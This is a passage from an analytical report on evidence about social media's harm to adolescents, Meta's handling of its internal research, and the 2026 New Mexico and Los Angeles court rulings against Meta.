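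Felton (2026) explains in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that most trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while their friends carry on, whereas the theory that social media damaged teenagers' mental health is about nearly all of them joining and staying for years. A girl who has spent two years learning to compare herself with others may not lose the habit in three weeks, and a girl who never joins may still be left out when her friends organise their lives online. In a study that Haidt and Rausch cite, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but were willing to pay to give it up if most others on campus did the same. Small effects in these trials are therefore compatible with a large effect of mass adoption, though they do not demonstrate one, and Felton does not fully endorse the theory.

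### Whether social media harmed a generation

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level, such as a rise in the share of all teenagers who are depressed. But the National Academies' *To minimize harms and maximize benefits of social media to adolescent health* also says that social media has the potential to both harm and benefit adolescents. According to Haidt and Rausch, Zuckerberg nevertheless cited the report in Meta's defence before the US Senate.

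The committee relied on published research. Its members said they could answer only a limited number of questions without the platforms' cooperation and asked the companies to share data with researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023). Mercury, a one-week pilot, was by then three years old and still unpublished. It would probably not have changed the committee's conclusion, but the members could not know what else the companies held.

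Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is not reasonably safe for a child today, and that it was a substantial cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety in the 2010s. They concede that the historical claim is harder to prove. They ask readers to apply the civil-trial standard of "more likely than not" because they think wrongly calling the platforms safe would do far more harm than making children wait until 16 for an account. Other researchers see more harm in restriction than Haidt and Rausch do. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives, and *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026) mentions the concern that bans may push young people towards less regulated sites.

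A calculation by Haidt and Rausch shows how much the size of the effect matters. They use a well-being scale on which scores below a certain point suggest depression, and with the average and spread they use, about 7.7% of people fall below it. If everyone's well-being rose by 0.22 standard deviations, their figure from the pooled trials, that share would fall to about 5.0%, a reduction of roughly a third. With the 0.060 from the Facebook experiment, the same calculation gives a reduction of about a tenth. This fairly illustrates how a small shift in the average can matter to the people worst off, but it assumes that they benefit as much as everyone else.

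Their most direct evidence on whole populations comes from natural experiments, in which people's access to the internet or social media changed for reasons other than their own choices. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young people and women. Another study found more symptoms of mental illness at American colleges after Facebook opened to them between 2004 and 2006. But people use fast internet for much more than social media, and Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook did not yet have a news feed when it first reached the colleges.

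Most of the sceptics say that the evidence is too weak to establish a large effect, not that social media is harmless. Amy Orben of Cambridge and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford published an influential 2019 study that found only small associations with well-being. Orben has since led a review for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, DSIT stresses the lack of high-quality causal evidence and warns that public debate often confuses effects on individuals with effects on populations.

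Regional differences also make the historical claim harder to support. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Executive summary* that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, but that elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. Social media could still be part of the explanation in the West if people use it differently there or if it makes other problems worse.

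Expert reports do not settle how strong the evidence is either. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped (*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, 2026). A politician who reads only one of the reports could get a very partial view of the evidence.

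Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, may eventually provide better evidence about a whole population. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents to examine the ban's early effect on use. After three months, more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). With so few teenagers off the platforms, even a careful comparison of mental health before and after the ban would so far show little about the effect of leaving.

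### Sexual solicitation and extortion

A sexual message from an adult to a 13-year-old is itself a harm, so researchers don't need a month-long experiment to detect it. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents worldwide suffer direct harms on the major platforms every year. They count bullying and contact with sexual predators among these harms. People disagree about how often the harms happen, how much the platforms' design adds to them and whether the companies did enough.

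Estimates of how common a harm is can be unreliable even when the harm is real. Haidt and Rausch take the 13% of young teenagers who reported unwanted sexual advances in Instagram's 2021 survey, apply it to 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19, and get 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is 5.1 million. The 13% also describes only Instagram users aged 13 to 15, so extending it to older teenagers and other platforms is a guess.

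For sextortion, in which someone threatens to release a victim's sexual images, Haidt and Rausch use a figure from a court filing against Snap. In 2022 a member of Snap's safety staff wrote that the company received about 10,000 user reports a month, probably a small fraction of the true number because victims are embarrassed. That implies 120,000 reports a year, but not necessarily 120,000 victims, and the figure does not separate children from adults. They suggest the total across all platforms could be well over a million a year, but no count supports that yet. The reports Snap received are still enough to establish that it knew of a serious problem.

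### What each kind of case has to prove

A company can mislead people about a study even if the study later turns out to be wrong. In a consumer protection case such as New Mexico's, the state has to show that the company's statements were false or misleading. If a company says it has no evidence that its product makes people feel worse, a result like Mercury's can make that statement misleading even if later trials put the effect near zero. If the company says its product is safe for children, the state also needs some evidence of risk, because whether the claim is true depends partly on how dangerous the product is. Such evidence is easier to provide for sexual exploitation than for depression.

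A young person who sues for negligence has to prove that the company's carelessness helped cause her own injury. An average effect can't settle this, because an average of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone was slightly affected, or that most people were unaffected and a few were badly hurt. Her medical history, her use of the app and the testimony of people who treated her are more informative. The Los Angeles jury that found for the plaintiff reached a conclusion about one woman, so scientists can accept its verdict without believing that Instagram or YouTube raised the national rate of depression.

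In a public nuisance case like New Mexico's, both independent research on harm to the community and the company's internal files matter. School districts that sue over their costs have to link problems among their own students to the platforms' design rather than to other causes. A COPPA claim doesn't require proof of deception or psychological harm, because it concerns parents' consent to data collection.

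## How the evidence was kept from parents, regulators and the public

Keeping internal research private is usually legal, but it can become deception when the company also tells the public something the research contradicts. The best-documented examples come from Meta, and judges or juries have ruled on only a few of them.

### Stopping a study, or not publishing it

Project Mercury was a Meta experiment in which people stopped using Facebook. Meta's researchers thought its design was "of much higher quality" than that of outside studies, and called it one of the company's first causal approaches to understanding Facebook's effect on people's lives. After people in the pilot tests reported feeling better without Facebook, Meta ended the project.

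The school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, also quotes an employee who worried that if the results were bad and Meta did not publish them, a leak would draw comparisons with tobacco companies that knew "cigs were bad" and kept it to themselves. The districts write that this is exactly what Meta did. But the employee was speaking hypothetically about how secrecy would look, so the remark does not establish that anyone at Meta thought the pilot had proved harm.

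Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave his fullest explanation in a Twitter statement that Legal Reader quotes. He said the researchers had designed the study to overcome the effect of participants' expectations, and the pilot was meant to check whether the design did this. It did not, he said, so the study went no further.

That is a legitimate reason to abandon a pilot, and Meta still pursued the question by taking part in the larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But that experiment's results took almost five years to appear, and the districts say Meta never disclosed the Mercury result.

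Outsiders cannot easily check Stone's explanation. The brief became public in November 2025 without the internal documents behind it, and Meta opposed their release, KSL reported. Meta agrees that it ended the study, but the claim that it did so because of the result is still unproven.

According to the districts, Meta also withheld its 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. One employee disliked the study's acronym, MYST, because it would make things "sound more interesting when/if it leaks". In another document, a senior Instagram researcher recommended that Meta "alert people to the effect that the product has on their brain", for example by explaining how other people's highlights change the way users see themselves. Meta did not do so. That decision is harder to defend than not publishing the surveys, because the researcher proposed warning users, not releasing a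 disputed statistic.

### Lawyers in the research process

According to two former Meta researchers, the company responded to Frances Haugen's 2021 leak by tightening its lawyers' control over research. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who both studied safety in Meta's virtual-reality headsets, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that Meta researchers working on sensitive subjects had to show an assigned lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. In one of his studies, 44% of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then told him to describe the problem as industry-wide and removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it did not want the data. He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors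 hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them.

Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 but did not hire a researcher dedicated to children's safety in the headsets' software until 2022, when it hired her. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said that her assigned lawyer told her what she could study, and that she was instructed not to investigate the kinds of harm children encountered in virtual reality. She therefore could not tell the senators what percentage of children experienced them. If her account is right, Meta prevented her from producing that figure, so there is no hidden figure for a court to uncover.

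In an interview in Germany, a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger sibling through Meta's headsets, according to PBS (2025), citing *The Washington Post*. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's allegations.

Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, Fox News reported. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022 on issues including youth safety and well-being. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said of the German interview that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The company also denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said lawyers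 never edited results.

Sattizahn answered these points in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He wrote that he and five other current and former employees, who had all given sworn declarations, had never alleged a blanket ban and had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. He said lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. He also wrote that the German interview did not break privacy law, because the team had not interviewed the younger child or recorded anything that identified the child, and the mother had consented.

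Meta could have approved 180 studies and still removed the most revealing questions from them, so the number of studies does little to settle this dispute. The privacy argument could be valid if the recording identified a young child, but if Meta deleted the recording, as Sattizahn says, nobody can now check whether it did. The researchers' accounts are first-hand and come with thousands of pages of documents, but no court has ruled on them.

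### The dispute over privilege

A month after the hearing, a court did rule on some of the lawyers' advice. The District of Columbia had sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents from late 2022 and 2023, then took them back, claiming they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

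In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability. The lawyers gave this advice because government investigators could use the material. The third document was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms, and the fourth was about their advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their work. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

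Privilege has a "crime-fraud" exception for advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District also apply it to some other serious misconduct. Williams rejected the District's other two arguments but held that this exception applied, because the advice appeared aimed at obscuring Meta's liability when the company already faced lawsuits. She ordered Meta to return the documents.

The judge found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice for an improper purpose. She wrote that the court was not being asked to decide whether Meta had in fact followed it. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

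In January 2026, two California courts considered the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the first ruling, by a federal judge. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta's appeal, quotes both rulings. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

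The DC Court of Appeals refused in July to overturn Williams's orders. It would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That is a demanding test, so the refusal does not mean the appeal judges would have ruled as she did.

The business groups argue that companies need candid legal advice, and that lawyers routinely stop employees from presenting one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. Careful review can make research more accurate. For example, a lawyer could reasonably have objected to the Instagram slide that referred to "one in three teen girls" when the figure applied only to those who already had body image problems. But removing a finding because investigators might use it makes a report less informative, even if every remaining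 sentence is true.

The California approach protects evidence only for people who sue. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge ruled that Meta could keep its lawyers' advice to alter a slide deck private but had to produce the original (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The states' lawyers could then read the original, but an executive deciding on a safety feature in the meantime might have seen only the altered version, and a parent would have seen neither.

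### Publishing a more reassuring number

Meta's main published safety statistic, "prevalence", can look reassuring even when many teenagers are having bad experiences. It measures the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. In one public report, Meta put the upper limit for content breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm at 0.05% of views. But in a 2021 internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had come across self-harm or suicide on the platform in the past week. Among those aged 13 to 15, the figure was 8.4%.

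Both figures can be right. Suppose a teenager sees 200 posts and videos a day, or 1,400 a week. At a prevalence of 0.05%, one view in 2,000 breaks the rule, so she can expect

1,400 × 0.0005 = 0.7 such views a week.

If these posts turn up at random in everyone's feed, her chance of seeing at least one in a week is

1 − (0.9995)^1,400 ≈ 50%.

Even if the true rate were a tenth of Meta's upper limit, about 6.8% of such teenagers, or 68,000 in every million, would see at least one each week. That is very close to the survey result.

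But feeds are not random, and a user who lingers on posts about self-harm may get more of them. If all the rule-breaking views in the first example went to 6.7% of teenagers, each of them would see about 10 a week and the rest would see none. The prevalence would still be 0.05%. A parent therefore cannot tell from the published number whether many children see such posts occasionally or a few vulnerable children see them every day.

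The survey and the public report also counted different things. In the survey, users reported from memory on seeing people harm themselves or threaten to, which can include posts that Meta's rules allow. Prevalence is a reasonable way to judge how well Meta enforces its rules. The complaint is that Meta published prevalence but kept the survey results private. A former employee testified that Meta's public data gave a "deliberately incomplete picture". The New Mexico judge found that the reports do not adequately disclose the risks, and that finding did not depend on whether Meta intended this.

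The districts say Meta made a similar choice about problematic use. In April 2019, an executive told Mark Zuckerberg that 55% of Facebook users in the United States had mild problematic use and 3.1% had severe problematic use. Meta's published research gave 3.1% "as an upper bound" for all problematic use, which is misleading because that figure covered only severe cases. Leaving out the mild category could be justified, since a definition that covers more than half of all users may include many people with no serious difficulty, but 3.1% should then have been presented as an estimate of severe use. Later in 2019, Meta surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions and put problematic use at 12.5%, a result the districts say it did not publish. Meta says the brief as a whole relies on selective quotation.

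Companies can also reassure parents through organisations that parents already trust. TikTok sponsored the National PTA, the main association of parents and teachers in the United States, and TikTok officials wrote that the association would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall", according to KSL's report on the brief. This is evidence of how much influence TikTok's staff thought they had bought, but it does not establish that the association told parents anything untrue.

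### Answers to legislators

In late 2020, US senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if increased use of its platform among teenage girls correlated with increased signs of depression. They asked the same about anxiety. In December, the company answered "No" to both questions without elaborating.

The districts call these answers lies. They cite the Mercury pilot, which Meta's researchers had presented three months earlier, and the 2019 slide reporting that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression. Neither directly contradicts the answers, because the pilot was not a study of teenage girls and the slide reported what teenagers believed caused their problems. But the senators had asked what Facebook was able to find out. The company could match survey answers to records of activity, and had planned to do so in Mercury, so it probably could have calculated the correlation.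 A fuller answer would have mentioned the related research, which the senators had no reason to ask for after hearing only "No".

Zuckerberg also told Congress three times that he did not give his teams goals of increasing the time people spent on Meta's platforms. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him under oath, he confirmed that he had said this and that a 2016 document listed a 12% increase in time spent as a goal. An old goal does not contradict a later statement about current practice. His statements to Congress are harder to reconcile with another document, which, according to the districts, set targets for Instagram of 40 minutes per daily user in 2023 and 46 minutes in 2026. Meta could argue that these were forecasts rather than goals, and the brief does not include enough of the document to judge.

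In a third example, Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told senators in September 2021 that the company used AI to find content promoting eating disorders "and to remove it". Meta later acknowledged in discovery that its software for detecting such posts did not automatically delete any of them, no matter how likely it rated a post to break the rules. Davis's statement could still be true if the software flagged posts for human reviewers, who then removed them, but a senator would probably have thought the process was more automatic.

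No court has decided whether these answers were deceptive. In the case brought by state attorneys general, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to rule on individual statements before trial because neither side had identified which ones were at issue. The court ordered the states to identify them, but the case settled before a verdict.

### Outside researchers' access to data

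Independent researchers could find some of what a company does not publish, but they depend on the company for data. The tool CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading, and how many reactions, comments and shares they received. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it for free. Meta closed it in August 2024, although many research and civil society groups had asked the company to keep it running through that year's US election.

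Meta said that CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, had more complete data, including how often people viewed a post, which CrowdTangle did not show. Academics and non-profit researchers have to apply for access, and the new tool may be better for those who are approved. Most news organisations do not qualify.

The closure of CrowdTangle was a limited loss for research on child safety. Researchers could use it to count public posts that encouraged extreme dieting, but not to see how many 14-year-olds had viewed them, what strangers wrote to those children in private messages or how the children felt afterwards. Only Meta could study these things, both before and after the closure.

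Companies often justify such limits by citing privacy. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. It said they were collecting other users' data without permission, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The privacy concern was real, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an academic's app. But an official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

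### What the states told the jury in August 2026

Four states made hidden research central to their case against Meta when the trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. They alleged that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, 2026). The court heard that one document described young users as "the best ones" and another described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). The states also claimed that Meta hid the damage to young users' mental health while continuing to collect their data (Euronews, *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial*, 2026).

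Meta replied that it works tirelessly to keep children safe, according to AsiaOne's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). A word like "hooked" may be a researcher's conclusion or office slang for keen users, and jurors would have needed the rest of the document to tell which. Stanciuc explained in *The Meta social media trial* (2026) that the jury was only advisory, so the judge would have had the final say. Because Meta settled in the second week, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the company had hidden its research.

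### Who decided

In all these cases, Meta alone decided what to study, what to keep and what to show. Some of its reasons may have been good, including a flawed pilot, a child's privacy and the need for careful wording. But Meta also decided whether those reasons were good enough, and the researchers who disagreed were its employees, who could object internally, resign or leak what they knew.

Meta has shown that it can work under different rules by giving Allcott and the other outside academics the final say over their analysis, but it did so voluntarily.

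## How the evidence came out and what the courts decided

Companies chose to publish very little of this evidence. Employees copied documents or testified about what they had seen, state investigators posed as children on the platforms, and plaintiffs obtained company files through lawsuits. New Mexico used all three kinds of evidence against Meta.

### Insiders, test accounts and discovery

An employee can make evidence public without waiting for a court. *The Wall Street Journal* published Frances Haugen's documents in the year she left Facebook. The families and school districts that began suing in 2022 needed about three years to make a comparable set of files public. But a leaker chooses which documents to copy, and the company can dispute what they mean, as Facebook did with the Instagram slides.

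Former employees can also explain how a product works. Arturo Béjar led the company's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, he testified that Instagram is very good at connecting people with whatever interests them, including adults whose interest is "little girls". Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described the same ability more favourably, saying that increasingly sophisticated ranking connects people with content they like.

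In 2023, New Mexico's agents created accounts posing as children, then documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, as Newsday (2026) reported. Investigators can do this without the company's cooperation, and the results are easy for jurors to understand. But a few test accounts cannot show how often real children have the same experience, and they provide little evidence of what executives knew.

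Some of that missing evidence came out in discovery. In internal tests in June 2019, Meta's staff found that when users followed minors, Instagram would recommend similar accounts, along with photos of teenagers. A document from the same month reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, an employee in October 2020 blamed the People You May Know feature for four fifths of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

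The 26% figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of the people recommended to ordinary adults were teenagers. If that was also about a quarter, the software was not recommending children to groomers at a higher rate than to other adults. Either way, it was recommending children to people Meta had reason to suspect, and the document shows that some staff knew this in 2019.

The New Mexico jury saw such documents almost seven years later. The state sued in December 2023, Meta tried to move the case to federal court and then to have it dismissed, and the trial began in February 2026. Discovery also depends on someone suing, and usually on the court rejecting the company's first attempts to end the case. For claims against online platforms, that often means overcoming a Section 230 defense.

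### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 protects a company if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information. A parent who sues Instagram because a stranger's post upset her child will probably lose, because all three conditions apply. Plaintiffs have therefore focused on the second condition and sued over duties that a company would have even if it were not a publisher.

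One such duty is to design a reasonably safe product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court considered a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and a reward system that encouraged users to pursue undisclosed achievements. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from liability for the predictable consequences of a design that encouraged dangerous behaviour. In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a claim that TikTok had knowingly designed addictive features to keep young people on the app.

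A different federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who unintentionally hanged herself. A user had made the video, but the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. This approach lets plaintiffs challenge recommendations of particular posts, but it also lets the company argue that the First Amendment protects those recommendations as its own speech.

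Judge Bryan Biedscheid relied on these three rulings when he rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to New Mexico's nuisance claim. He reasoned that the state wanted to hold Meta liable for the effects of its platforms' design, not for what users had posted. The New Mexico Department of Justice called this the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence. Biedscheid is a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow his decision.

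A failure-to-warn claim works in much the same way, because a company can tell parents that a feature carries a risk without editing or removing any post. Claims about a company's own statements are simpler still. When a Meta executive says Instagram is safe for teenagers, Meta is the speaker, so a legal claim about that statement does not depend on information from someone else.

Design and content are sometimes hard to separate. Infinite scroll would keep few teenagers awake if the posts were dull, and a recommendation system does more damage when it recommends posts about self-harm than posts about football. In the Los Angeles trial, jurors were not supposed to consider the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. They therefore had to judge how the apps worked without considering much of what made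 them attractive or upsetting.

### New Mexico: the jury's verdict

New Mexico brought two kinds of claim, so Judge Biedscheid split the trial into two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claims under the Unfair Practices Act. The judge kept most of the evidence about harm to the whole state for the second phase, which he would decide himself. That left the jurors to focus on the platforms' risks and what Meta had or had not told young users about them.

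The state argued that Meta's public assurances conflicted with its internal research, much of which the company had kept secret. Jurors considered specific statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety. They also considered Meta's failure to enforce its ban on users under 13, and how common content about teenage suicide was on its platforms.

Meta's lawyers said the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some got through. One of them, Kevin Huff, told jurors that the state had to prove Meta had intentionally lied, and that no witness or document had shown this (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). After a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had wilfully engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and in unconscionable ones, meaning practices that took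 unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience.

The penalty came from a count of teenagers. The judge told jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had known. Jurors settled on 37,500 for each of the two counts and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation:

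2 × 37,500 = 75,000 violations

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The state had asked for the same penalty on both counts for each of its 208,700 monthly teenage users, or about $2.09 billion in total. The jury accepted about 18% of the state's number of teenagers. One juror, Linda Payton, told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on that number, but that she thought each child was worth the maximum penalty.

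According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), 37,500 is a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of about 150,000. The state's count of teenage users was well above that. Some teenagers may have had more than one account, in which case the state's request was too high even under the state's own theory.

The verdict establishes, subject to appeal, that Meta misled people about its platforms' risks and that jurors thought better information would have mattered to tens of thousands of teenagers. The 75,000 violations are not a count of false statements, because jurors could have reached the same number whether they found one important statement misleading or twenty. The number also doesn't measure how many teenagers Instagram made ill.

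### New Mexico: the public nuisance ruling

Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury from 4 to 22 May. The state had to prove that Meta had unreasonably interfered with a right of the general public. Meta argued that its platforms, unlike air or water pollution, did not interfere with any such right, and that young people in New Mexico also used other companies' apps, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

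On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled for the state. He found that the harm spread from the apps to schools, hospitals and the police. An assistant principal in Albuquerque testified about a girl who stayed in the school bathroom instead of going to class because someone was sexually exploiting her. A psychiatrist said that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated.

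The police described a problem with Meta's reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Companies send these reports to a national centre, which passes them on to investigators. About 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant before officers could read them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. The commander of the state's unit for internet crimes against children testified that most were "junk tips".

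Meta did not have to be the only cause of the nuisance to be liable for it. The state's own representative had testified that Snapchat was the main platform criminals used for sextortion, but educators had told the judge that Instagram caused the most trouble in their schools. The judge also drew on a California lead paint case, in which the court held that a company could be liable for a nuisance to which others had contributed.

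The judge's conclusions about mental health went further than the scientific consensus. Zachary Ward, an expert witness on health science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils and adjusted for other influences it recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. They made up 21% of the children who had any mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of all children that age had at least one, so the category must be broad.

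Ward's estimates rely on correlations, which do not by themselves establish causation, and they cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Three of Meta's experts testified that existing studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems, which is close to what the National Academies concluded in 2023.

Biedscheid thought these experts had considered too little of the evidence, and found Ward's analysis reasonable and consistent with other testimony. The civil standard of proof did not require him to wait for scientific certainty. He also wrote that, even without Ward's percentages, Meta's methods of increasing engagement would very probably have increased anxiety, depression and lost sleep. That reasoning makes his ruling less dependent on the survey, but it depends on a judgement about how the features affect teenagers, which Meta's experts disputed.

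The judge's findings about disclosure are easier to support. Lawyers showed at trial that the company's home page had no direct link to the section containing Meta's reports on harmful content, and that a user of the app had to open a menu, choose "help" and then find the community guidelines. The judge concluded that Meta's disclosures were not clear or visible enough, and that this was itself "a significant contributing cause" of the nuisance, because parents and teachers could not protect children from risks they did not understand.

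Biedscheid did not find that Meta had deliberately made the reports hard to locate. He referred to Meta's "misrepresentations", but he relied on the jury's verdict to establish Meta's liability for them.

### What the judge ordered, and what he refused

The state had asked Meta to pay $3.7 billion to address the nuisance, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He shortened the state's proposed plan from 15 years to five, refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics, and reduced the total because other companies shared responsibility. With the jury's penalty, the judgment comes to $942 million, about a day and a half of Meta's revenue at its late-2025 rate.

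The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. Meta had proposed or already introduced many of these changes. He noted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, and he barred the company from weakening the required minimum protections for five years unless the state or the court agreed.

| Subject | What Meta must do | What the judge refused to order |
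|---|---|---|
| Time and notifications | Limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across both apps; stop most notifications to them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Changes to autoplay or infinite scroll |
| Recommendations | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult with no connection to the child | Other changes to the design of its algorithms |
| Messages | Stop adults with no connection to a minor from messaging the child | An end to encryption on Facebook |
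| Age | Ask for proof of age when its systems predict that a user is under 13 | The state's stricter age checks, such as a judge's ruling on a child's age |
| AI chatbots | Prevent romantic or sexualised exchanges with under-18s | None |
| Information | Show teenagers a weekly banner, and adults a monthly one, with links to safety information | None |
| Oversight | Report to the court twice a year on its compliance | An independent child safety monitor |

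The time limit works out to about three hours a day, which is generous for a measure meant to reduce compulsive use. As PBS pointed out, features such as autoplay were the main targets of the argument that the platforms are addictive, and the order does not restrict them. Biedscheid agreed with the state that these features encourage problematic use. But he thought restricting them would interfere with how Meta presents posts, which could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. It would also put Meta at a disadvantage, since competitors outside the lawsuit could keep the same features.

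The state got around Section 230 by holding Meta liable for the effects of its design, but the judge would not order changes to the parts of that design most closely tied to users' posts. He said industry-wide rules on those features would have to come from legislators or regulators.

The judge refused to appoint a monitor because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure and by what standard. One supporter of the ruling told PBS that someone "in an official capacity" would now be checking the companies' work. For the most part, though, Meta will write the reports and the state will have to look for problems in them. The judge can appoint a monitor later if disputes over a particular requirement become frequent.

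The order makes some information easier to obtain. Meta must keep its Content Library open to qualified researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which methods are appropriate. Meta must also tell the state how much new child sexual abuse material it detects. But Biedscheid did not require Meta to publish internal studies like those that helped the state win its case, so if Meta repeated its 2022 study of problematic use, the order would give parents no right to see the results.

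### The Los Angeles verdict

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a different kind of case, brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, arguing that they had designed their platforms to be addictive and had contributed to her mental health problems. *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, so the jury considered only Meta and YouTube.

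Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. It also said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its feed of short videos, since the feature began in 2020, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). That is a strong point about the endless feed in Shorts, but it has little bearing on the rest of YouTube, which had autoplay long before Shorts.

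The jury answered the same seven questions about each company, as recorded in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Two were about negligence:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
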